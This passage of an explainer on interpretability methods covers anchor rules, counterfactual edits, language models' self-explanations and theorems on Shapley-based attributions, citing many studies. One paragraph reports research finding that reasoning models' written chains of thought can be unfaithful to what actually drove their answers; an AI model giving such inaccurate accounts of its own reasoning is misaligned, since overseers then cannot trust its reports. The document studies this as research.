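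An algorithm called KL-LUCB chooses which candidate rule to test next. For each candidate, it keeps a range of plausible precisions, which narrows as results come in. At each step it samples one copy for the candidate with the highest average so far (the leader) and one for the other candidate whose range reaches highest (the rival). It stops when the top of the rival's range is no more than a tolerance ε (0.1 in the 2018 paper) above the bottom of the leader's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leader's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. Weak candidates use few runs because their ranges soon fall too low for the algorithm to pick them.

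The winning rule must still pass the 0.95 threshold. If its range includes 0.95, the program draws more copies until the whole range is above or below 0.95.

A *greedy* search carries only the best rule into the next round, so it can't undo a bad choice. Ribeiro and colleagues use a *beam search*, which carries several rules forward (ten in their experiments). Whenever a rule passes the threshold, it replaces the best anchor so far if it has higher coverage. The program also drops every candidate that covers no more than the best anchor, since adding conditions can't increase coverage. The search ends when no candidates are left. In the 2018 paper, explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

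### "This movie is not bad", continued

The invented classifier for "This movie is not bad" shows why a beam helps. Suppose the copies replace every word outside the rule. Fixing "not" and "bad" then gives the same shares of positive labels as before, and fixing an irrelevant word such as "movie" leaves the share at 0.50. The table omits "This" and "is", which are equally irrelevant. Its last column assumes coverage is counted on copies that keep each word half the time.

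| Words in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "movie" | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| "bad" | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| "movie", "not" | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| "movie", "bad" | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| "not", "bad" | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| "movie", "not", "bad" | 0.97 | 0.125 |

A greedy search picks "movie" first, because 0.50 is the highest precision for a single word. It must then build on "movie", and it passes the threshold only with all three words. A beam search that keeps two rules also keeps "not", tries adding "bad" in the next round, and finds the short rule. Both rules are 97% precise, but the short one covers twice as many copies. Unlike the SHAP scores, the short rule doesn't imply that "bad" helps by itself.

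The precision and coverage columns come from different recipes, whereas the formal definition uses one recipe for both. If the copies in the precision column also kept each word half the time, half of those that contain "not" would contain "bad" too. The precision of "not" would be (0.40 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.685, against about 0.54 for "bad" and 0.49 for "movie". Even a greedy search would then start with "not" and find the short rule at once. The choice of recipe can therefore change which anchor a user sees for the same model and sentence.

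### Precise on which texts?

For text, the 2018 paper describes replacing words with random words of the same part of speech, preferably ones with a similar meaning, which keeps the sentences coherent and the same length. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) found in *A Sea of Words* that the software the team released instead gives each word outside the rule a 50% chance of being replaced with "UNK", for "unknown", by default. Users can choose to have the language model BERT suggest natural replacements, but in a test by Lopardo and colleagues this was ten times slower and gave longer anchors.

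The guarantee applies only to copies made by the chosen recipe. If the recipe produces "UNK movie UNK not bad", a precision of 0.97 describes the model's behaviour on damaged sentences, which may differ from its behaviour on real ones. Bassan and colleagues warn that such unnatural mixtures can make a rule look sufficient when it is not, or the reverse. Replacing words with other words instead of "UNK" doesn't always solve this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a system that answers questions about pictures and found that, for one photograph, "What" alone was an anchor for the answer "dog". The rule exposed a real oddity, since the system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture. But the copies used to establish the rule included "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", which no user is likely to ask.

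Even fluent copies can leave out important cases. The review "The plot is not original and the acting is bad" contains both "not" and "bad", so a reader who applies the rule as written will expect a positive label. But no copy of "This movie is not bad" has that structure, because the replacements leave the fixed words in their places, so the measured precision is not evidence of how the model will label this review.

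Bassan and colleagues distinguish three strengths of sufficiency. A *baseline* sufficient reason keeps the output the same when one fixed value, such as a mask symbol, replaces the rest of the input. A *probabilistic* one, such as an anchor, keeps the output the same for most random replacements. A *robust* one keeps it the same for every replacement in a given range, and checking this requires formal verification instead of sampling.

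### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME on three tabular datasets on people's incomes, rearrests of released prisoners, and loans. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 decision trees and a small neural network, and explained individual predictions. A program then used each explanation to predict the model's output for people in a separate test set.

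It is clear when an anchor applies to a new person, but users of LIME must judge for themselves when its scores apply. The researchers simulated two such users. The naive user applied the scores to everybody. The tuned user made a prediction only when the scores gave a high enough probability. The researchers set that cut-off using the test data, which no real user could do, so that the tuned user's precision matched that of the anchors. The table gives the range across the three models, in per cent.

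| Dataset | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6–96.2 | 79.6–81.0 | 7.6–10.7 | 17.3–21.6 |
| Rearrest | 93.4–95.8 | 65.7–76.6 | 1.1–6.8 | 1.5–17.3 |
| Loans | 96.7–99.7 | 77.0–80.2 | 16.6–28.6 | 5.4–12.2 |

The anchors were far more precise than naive LIME, but a typical anchor applied to few people, and tuned LIME covered more people in five of the nine comparisons. Choosing anchors that complement each other increases coverage considerably. For the decision trees that predicted rearrest, one random anchor covered 4.8% of cases, while ten anchors chosen this way covered about half.

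Precision stayed near 95% on real test cases that the search had not used, which is encouraging. However, the perturbed copies for tables take everything outside the rule from a real row, so they closely resemble the test cases. Perturbed copies of a text do not resemble other texts as closely, and the experiment included no text. Simulated users also never misread a rule, which is one reason the researchers then tested 26 students.

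Some anchors gave grounds for changing a model. One rule for predicting rearrest applied to unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair in bail decisions.

### Limits that the inventors list

Near a model's decision boundary, almost any change to the input changes the output, so an anchor has to fix nearly all of the input. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The anchor fixed nine of the twelve known facts about him, including his country, race, age group and occupation. A reader learns little from it except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be the better choice in such cases, although readers may still apply its scores too widely.

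Two anchors with different outputs can also apply to the same new input. The researchers think this is unlikely, because both rules are precise, and recommend raising the threshold if it happens. They regard realistic perturbations as an unsolved problem for all methods of this type. Complex outputs are also a problem. If a model assigns ten labels at once, a separate anchor for each may be too much to read, but a single anchor for the whole set may be long and strange.

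### What theory says about anchors for text

Lopardo and colleagues asked what anchors look like when the right explanation is already known. They analysed an idealised version of the method that tries every rule. It picks the shortest rule that passes the threshold, as the default software aims to do, and breaks ties by choosing the most precise. Their classifiers use TF-IDF, which turns a text into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight and ignores word order.

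They proved that the idealised version never includes a word that the classifier ignores, but the released software sometimes does. When they gave a classifier a weight of exactly zero for "indie", the word still appeared in four of the anchors they obtained over 100 runs. They attribute this to the shortcuts in the search. An anchor that mentions race, for example, is therefore good reason to suspect that a model uses race, but a developer should confirm it with another test.

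The idealised version can also leave out a word that the classifier needs. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and a review contains "good" once and "very" five times. The software flips a separate coin for each "very", so all five disappear in only 1 of 32 copies. The rule "good" therefore has a precision of about 0.97. It passes the threshold and is shorter than the correct rule, so it is chosen. With four occurrences, the precision would be about 0.94 and the rule would have to include "very". A reader of the shorter anchor would wrongly expect any review containing "good" to be labelled positive. LIME avoids this problem by removing all occurrences of a word together.

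An anchor also gives only one sufficient reason, even if there are several. If a classifier accepts either "good" or the combination of "not" and "bad", and a review contains all three words, the idealised version always returns "good", so the reader doesn't learn that "not" and "bad" together would also have been enough.

For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues showed that the anchor consists of the words that contribute most to the label. The method takes words in order of their weight multiplied by their rarity until the precision is high enough. This holds under some technical conditions, including that the anchor takes up less than half of the text. The result is reassuring, but it also means that the anchor for such a classifier is the top of a list of attribution scores.

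They then compared this prediction with the software's anchors on three sets of reviews. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either set. The average overlap was between 0.32 and 0.69 over all positive predictions, and between 0.59 and 0.82 when the classifier was less than 75% sure. Anchors tend to be long when a prediction is close. A confident prediction stays the same when many words are removed, so many short rules pass and the software picks one more or less at random. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) adds that the official software is not designed to return the best anchor.

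For neural networks with up to 20 layers, the anchors overlapped to a similar degree with the words the output was most sensitive to. This result comes from experiments rather than a proof, and these networks also took word counts as input. None of the theorems covers modern language models, which process words in order.

### The cost for language models

An anchor search, like LIME, is slow when every copy needs a call to a language model. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 0.18 seconds per explanation for a set of decision trees on income data. The average was 513 seconds for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which labelled short film reviews as positive or negative.

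MAnchors saves time by reusing work from earlier explanations. Whenever it explains a text from scratch, it stores an unfinished rule from the middle of the search, with a precision of about 0.8. For a new text, it searches its memory for a similar one. If it finds one, it replaces each word of the stored rule with the closest word in the new text. A stored rule of "best", from "This is the best movie that I've ever seen", could become "nice" for a sentence about a helpful person. The normal search then adds words to this rule until its precision reaches 0.95.

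On Llama 3, this cut the average time to 59 seconds, 8.74 times faster, and reduced the number of sampled copies by 87%. Because the program still tests the final rule on the model, a poor match mainly makes the rule longer. The average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 words, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. On the smaller model Gemma-2-2B, the speedup was only 4.56 times on film reviews and 2.91 times on news topics. Coverage on the film reviews fell from 0.17 to 0.13, or almost a quarter, though Yu and colleagues call the changes in coverage modest.

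Someone who wants a single explanation saves nothing, since the memory starts empty. The researchers also set δ to 0.6 for both methods. By their definition, this guarantees only a 0.4 probability of meeting the precision threshold, although they measured nearly identical precision for the two methods.

### Rules about concepts

Rules made of words cover few texts, because the same opinion can appear in many different words. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) replaces the words with concepts, such as the topics a film critic would notice in a review. Its framework, first named ConLUX and renamed UnCLE in 2026, uses one language model to list the concepts in a text and another to write new texts that contain some of them and lack others. The usual anchor search then runs on these texts.

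When DeepSeek-V3 classified film reviews, the average coverage of its anchors rose from 4.7% with words to 23.5% with concepts. For a fine-tuned BERT, it rose from 3.9% to 24.5%. Precision also improved by an average of 13 percentage points across the text and image tasks. The new texts are complete sentences, which removes the problem of damaged copies, but a concept rule can be no more reliable than the model that writes them. GPT-4o judged that 97.7% of DeepSeek-V3's rewritten film reviews had the right concepts, but it had also chosen those concepts, so this check was not independent.

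Readers may disagree about whether a concept, such as praise for the acting, is present in a review, but anyone can see whether it contains the words "not" and "bad". Liu and colleagues tested concept rules on 18 graduate students, using images. When the students predicted that a model's output would stay the same, they were right 72% of the time with concept rules and 64% with concept scores. The rules were about 97% precise for the same image model on another dataset. The 72% and 97% figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that people didn't always apply the rules correctly.

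### Anchors when the output is free text

Just as LIME and SHAP need a number to explain, an anchor needs a test of whether the output has stayed the same. A chatbot rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so the usual solution is to pick a property of the answer and look for a rule that preserves it.

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for anchors for a single word in the output of a system that translated English into Portuguese, where the word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun. When "This", "is" and "question" appeared in the English sentence, the translation contained the feminine "Esta". With "problem" in place of "question", it contained the masculine "Este". These rules suggest that the system had learned the grammar, but they explain only one word of the translation.

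*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define the property as a yes-or-no test. Its rules concern the documents that a system retrieves before it answers. In the paper's example, a medical assistant asks for a treatment for Long COVID and keeps getting the wrong answer, calcium supplements. A separate language model tests whether the answer recommends a treatment not on a list of effective ones. The resulting rule is that the answer is always wrong when the second of three documents is present. Whoever maintains the database can then inspect that document.

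Unlike anchors, these rules have to hold for every combination of the retrieved documents. With three documents, checking a rule about one of them takes four runs. Finding all the rules can take 2ⁿ runs for *n* documents, or 1,024 for ten. The program starts with all the documents and works down to smaller sets. If a set fails the test, no rule that names only documents from that set can be valid, so the program skips those rules. The result is exact for this question and these documents but doesn't cover a rephrased question or a new document.

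Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, which makes it harder to justify saying that a rule "always" holds an output in place. Rorseth and colleagues acknowledge that a language model used as a judge can also vary from run to run. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that researchers should compare distributions of answers instead of single answers. Randomness also weakens the guarantee that the search for an anchor will succeed. If a model recommends an unsafe treatment in 90% of its answers to the unchanged prompt, a rule that fixes the entire prompt has a precision of 0.90. This is below the usual threshold, so the search can no longer fall back on that rule.

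*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) presents a related method that removes text from the worked examples in a prompt for as long as the logical content of the output stays the same. On average, it could remove 65% of the characters. The remaining text was mostly identifiers and statements of constraints, while ordinary prose could be removed. This result is closer to a baseline sufficient reason than to an anchor, because the method tests only deletion. The output might still change if other text replaced what was removed.

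## Counterfactual edits and explanations the model writes itself

A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would alter the model's output, whereas an anchor is a part of the input that keeps the output the same. For "This movie is not bad", where the anchor was "not" with "bad", a counterfactual might be "This movie is bad", which the hypothetical classifier would very probably label negative. Someone whose loan application has been rejected usually wants a counterfactual explanation.

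### The smallest change that alters the output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed statements of this form: the output was *y* because the input was *x*, and if the input had been *x*′, the output would have been *y*′. Many inputs would give *y*′, so they look for the closest one:

minimise d(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

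In practice, the method minimises λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + d(*x*, *x*′), where *f* is the model and d is a measure of distance, and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target *y*′. For tables of numbers, the suggested distance divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adds up the results. This tends to give edits that change only a few features, and such edits are easier to explain to a person.

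*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) showed that, for rules without exceptions, sufficient conditions and counterfactuals determine each other. The classifier described earlier accepts a review that contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". If a review contains all three words, an edit that changes the label has to break both sufficient conditions, so it must alter "good" and at least one of the other two words. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) states the general relation. Each minimal set of features to change is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set, and each minimal sufficient set is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from every minimal set of features to change. This relation can fail for anchors. A few of the copies that contain an anchor may still get a different label, so a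 counterfactual can leave the whole anchor unchanged.

A counterfactual can show that a model uses a feature but not that it ignores one. If the closest successful application differs from the real one in the applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but if it differs only in income, race may still have mattered. Wachter and colleagues describe a classifier of law students for which the counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white students. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because a single one may involve only things the person cannot change.

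### Finding edits that read like real text

An optimiser can raise an income by one dollar, but it cannot change a word by an equally small amount. Images do allow small changes, but the closest counterfactual often differs from the original too faintly to see. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the edited input must be realistic as well as close to the original. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) makes plausibility a formal constraint for text and lets the user choose how distance is measured.

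Writing and checking such an edit by hand takes four to five minutes and costs about $0.80, according to a study cited in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). A popular family of automatic methods first chooses which words to change, often using attribution scores, and then has a language model replace them.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) built a method of this kind in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. They first train a small language model, the editor, to restore hidden words from the remaining text and the label. The hidden words are the ones to which the classifier is most sensitive. To explain a prediction, MiCE hides part of the text, gives the editor a different label and collects 15 drafts with the gaps filled. It uses binary search to look for the smallest share of text it can hide and still change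 the classifier's output. MiCE carries the best three drafts into the next round and stops at the first draft that changes the output.

In one example, a model reads a letter whose writer says he or she will meet Ann "at the train station", and predicts that Ann will travel by train. MiCE changes the phrase to "at your home on foot", and the prediction becomes "on foot". Changing the prediction to "by car" would need a different edit, so the explanation depends on which alternative the user has in mind.

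MiCE changed the classifier's label for every film review tested, altering 17% of the words on average. For multiple-choice questions about a text, it succeeded 92% of the time and altered 33% of the words. In a 200-word review, 17% is about 35 words, and a reader may struggle to see which of them mattered.

Newer methods ask a large language model to write the whole edit, but its first attempt often fails to change the classifier's label. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tests each draft on the classifier and returns failures to the language model with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique. It stops at the first success because further revision can undo it. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the edits, the version with critiques changed 90% of labels on news articles, compared with 42% to 64% for three other methods. The classifier was BERT, so Llama was explaining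 another model's behaviour.

All these methods need a definition of "smallest". Researchers count changed words, compare grammatical structures, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Inserting "not" changes a sentence by one word but reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change most of the words and hardly affect the meaning. According to the survey, edits closer to the original typically change the label less often, so a method rarely does best at both staying close and changing the label. Even if researchers agreed on a measure of distance, they could not try every possible sentence to confirm that no smaller edit would work.

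### Explanations in the model's own words

The edit-finding methods run the model being explained on altered inputs, whereas a self-explanation is text that the model writes. How that text is connected to the answer depends on the form of the explanation.

*Reasoning written before the answer*, often called a chain of thought, can affect the answer because a language model takes its own earlier words as input for the next ones. But the reasoning may leave out other influences on the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found many behaviours of reasoning models whose causes were hard to predict from the visible reasoning, including cases where the reasoning was unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer. The user then gets an explanation of an answer the model might not otherwise have given.

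*A justification written after the answer* comes too late to influence it. Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 was an example. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models have no access to the process that produced their answers. This may be too strong, since a model computes each new word partly from its internal states from processing the question and the answer. It could in principle learn to report on those states, but ordinary training does little to encourage this.

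*A list of important words* looks like the output of LIME, but the model writes it without deleting any words or measuring their effect. The listed words may not have mattered, which a researcher can test by removing them and checking whether the model's answer changes.

*Attributions turned into prose by a second model* start from measurements of the explained model, such as LIME or SHAP scores, and the second model adds an interpretation. In the "not bad" example, SHAP gave "bad" a positive score, and the second model might invent a reason why the reviewer meant "bad" as praise. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which such narratives contained over-interpretations of the scores, omissions or made-up causes. They recommend a fixed output format and a step that checks the prose.

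### Testing models' counterfactuals to their own answers

A model can also write a counterfactual to its own answer. After the model answers a question, the researcher asks it to edit the question so that its answer would change, then gives it the edited question in a new conversation to see whether its answer changes. This kind of explanation is easier to test than the other forms because it contains a definite prediction.

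*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gives an example from school mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when the researchers asked it to solve that version.

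They tested seven models with up to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. On short film reviews, between 42% and 99% of the edits produced the intended label. On mathematics, only 0% to 13% produced the intended number. This partly reflects weak arithmetic, since the models had to produce an exact number without showing their working. When the earlier conversation remained in the model's context during the final step, success on mathematics rose to between 17% and 86%. That conversation contains the target number, so the higher figures are poor evidence that the models predicted their own behaviour. A user who checks a counterfactual in the same chat may be misled for the same reason.

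None of this shows whether the edits were larger than necessary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made that measurable by using prediction tasks with very few possible inputs. In one, the model is given only a person's age and level of education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000. There are 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find the smallest change that would alter each prediction. The other two tasks were about house prices and heart disease.

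They calculated the *excess distance* of each successful edit:

excess = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, smallest successful edit)

Distance runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset. Suppose a model says it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if a patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. The statement is true but overstates the change needed if the prediction already changes at 125, and it is false if the prediction changes only at 105.

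Mayne and colleagues found both kinds of error in all seven models they tested. When they asked for any counterfactual, nearly all the edits worked but changed much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3, the most capable model in the study, succeeded every time, but when asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When they asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows the results for o3, which succeeded about 40% of the time when asked for the smallest edit.

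| Dataset | Excess distance, any edit requested | Excess distance, smallest edit requested | Exactly the smallest edit, when requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 17.5% |

The low excess distances in the third column are less impressive than they look, because they exclude the failed edits, which were the majority. The successful edits came mostly from cases already close to the decision boundary. Someone who followed a failed explanation would make the recommended change and get the same decision.

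Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on ordinary text, asking them to classify film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Success rates ranged from 3% to 96.5%, and each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%, averaged over three ways of asking.

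Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. The two results are compatible, because replacing a few negative words with positive ones is usually enough to change the label of a film review. A model can therefore succeed even if it can't identify precisely where its own label would change. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would also have changed the label. One of their sample prompts contains the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The edited version calls the film "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which replaces every criticism and so doesn't show which of them mattered.

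One of the three prompts had the model list the important words first and then change only those. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this makes the edits smaller and closer to human reasoning, but less faithful. Their figures are more mixed. Listing the words first raised the success rate over the plain request in 11 of 20 comparisons, but lowered it on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. Even the largest models made only 50% to 59% of their changes, on average, to words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label.

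These studies provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because the newest model in any of them is o3, from the spring of 2025.

### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Mayne and colleagues also looked for the cause of the failures. They ruled out unstable predictions, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, where 91% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. They also ruled out trouble measuring distance for o3, which always identified the closest of four options. But in 30 samples of reasoning from a DeepSeek model, they found no attempt to predict its own answers. The model treated the task as a question about some other system. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

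If a model cannot predict its answer to a changed question, it can still be asked that question. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets models send the changed question to a fresh copy of themselves. The resulting explanation is based on an actual run, as in *iFlip*, so it does not require self-knowledge.

Training can also improve self-prediction. Karvonen and colleagues collected surprising behaviours, mostly from real conversations, and tested which edits to the prompt removed them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. They also trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on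 types of prompt they had not trained on, and became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 predicting from the transcript alone.

When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data, it predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the first model's accuracy does not show that it had learned to introspect. Other studies do find an advantage for self-explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to explain themselves do better than other models trained to explain them. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that models' self-explanations fitted their current behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to describe. The results may differ because the tasks did. Li and colleagues' tasks included describing internal features, while Karvonen and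 colleagues asked only about the effects of edits to a prompt.

Answering yes or no about a proposed edit is also easier than thinking of the right edit. Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write open-ended explanations. These helped weaker models predict what the explained model would do, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

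## What can be proved about explanations

SHAP scores and anchors come with mathematical guarantees, while a self-explanation has no guarantee of being true. Theorems and formal checks show how much a user can conclude from these scores and anchors.

### What the Shapley axioms settle

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley listed conditions, or *axioms*, that a fair division of a payoff should meet. For the words of a text, they are:

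- Efficiency, also called completeness or local accuracy: the scores add up to the model's output minus the base value.
- Symmetry: two words get the same score if each adds the same amount to every set of other words.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two others, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

Only the Shapley value meets all four axioms. The "not bad" classifier shows why. Its four outputs follow from a base of 0.50, a change of −0.10 when "not" is present, a change of −0.40 when "bad" is present, and a bonus of 0.97 when both are. Efficiency and the dummy axiom assign the −0.10 to "not" and the −0.40 to "bad". Symmetry splits the bonus into 0.485 for each word. Additivity then requires summing these parts, so the only possible scores are 0.385 for "not" and 0.085 for "bad". Any payoff can be broken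 into parts like these, so the argument works for any number of words. However, the axioms force the method to divide the bonus between the two words even though it belongs to the pair.

The scores are unique only after someone chooses how to represent unknown words. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together, in half of all texts, and a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Kong" and 0 otherwise. For a text with both words, the scores must add up to 0.5. An interventional value function gives "Kong" 0.5 and "Hong" 0. A conditional value function gives each word 0.25, even though the classifier doesn't use "Hong", because knowing either word is as good as knowing both. Both sets of scores satisfy every axiom, because the axioms apply to the payoffs, not the classifier. Only the interventional scores would help a developer find out which words the classifier uses.

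The axioms also don't support some conclusions people draw from the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Under the dummy axiom, a feature with no effect gets zero, but a feature can also get zero because its effects in different combinations of features cancel out.

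### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for some questions, such scores can be no better than guessing. Their theorem has three premises:

- The attribution method is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature on a path from a reference input to the real one.
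- The range of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour near the input, continued in straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are.
- The reference inputs include some outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Suppose a user has a question with two possible answers, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower a credit score, and answers it from the attribution alone. Let *p* be the user's lowest chance of being right across all cases where the truth is "raise", and *q* the same for "lower". By the theorem, *p* + *q* ≤ 1. Guessing without the attribution already reaches this limit, since tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ and always answering "raise" gives 1 + 0.

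An invented example shows how this happens. Three models use only a borrower's income, in thousands of dollars, to predict the probability of repayment. The applicant earns 50 and the reference income is 0. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the model's output at 50 minus its output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 40 | At 50 | At 60 | Score for income | Effect of a raise |
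|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 | Helps |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.3 | Hurts |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Helps |

Models A and B have the same score, but a raise has opposite effects in the two models. Models A and C behave identically around the applicant's income, but have different scores. The general proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

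The theorem is more significant than *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests. The paper dismisses it as unsurprising, arguing that nobody should expect a linear explanation to capture a highly nonlinear model, but the models in the table need only two or three straight pieces each. *Sum-of-Parts* also has its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem.

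The theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular trained model may be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random, the sign of the score contradicted the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but did not test text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

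The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete, or linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. Gradients also reliably predict the effect of very small changes. The proof assumes that a feature can take more than a few values. Many text methods only keep or delete a word, but the same failure is still possible with them. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.2 probability of being positive with neither "superb" nor "masterpiece", 0.8 with only "superb", 0.9 with only "masterpiece", and 0.7 with both. The probability drops with both because so much praise looks sarcastic. The Shapley value of "superb" is +0.2, yet deleting the word from the review with both raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9.

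Someone with a precise question about a model can instead run it on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to tell whether a 5% change in the input can move the output by more than 1%, assuming the output never changes faster than the input. When ten features change together, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, five runs are enough for a single feature.

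### Why two sound methods can disagree

In the "not bad" example, adding "bad" to an otherwise random sentence lowers the share of positive labels by 0.40. Deleting it from the full sentence lowers the share by 0.57. Its Shapley value is +0.085. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and software could report any of them as the importance of "bad". Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense until someone has specified choices such as which of these effects to measure.

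For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on a network that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. This is a strict measure, and random rankings would score about 2%. Over all words, LIME's rank correlation with other methods was 0.4 to 0.6 and Kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either settled such conflicts by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

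The network was an LSTM, a type largely replaced by transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Explanation methods also disagree on transformers, but studies differ on which methods agree most. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient-based methods agreed best with one another, while *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found the closest agreement between SHAP and LIME. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) shows a 13-word sentence for which no two methods gave the same top four words, and 12 of the 13 appeared in at least one top four. However, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for SHAP and two gradient-based methods when they scored a language model's internal features.

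In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), Admoni, Amir and colleagues had Llama 3 models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. They ranked the explanations by how far the same words in the question had influenced both the answer and the explanation, measuring influence once with LIME and once with a version of Integrated Gradients. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and agreement on the top three was about 0.6. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but random rankings of five items would give the same figures. Training a model to improve its score under one method mostly did not improve its score under the other.

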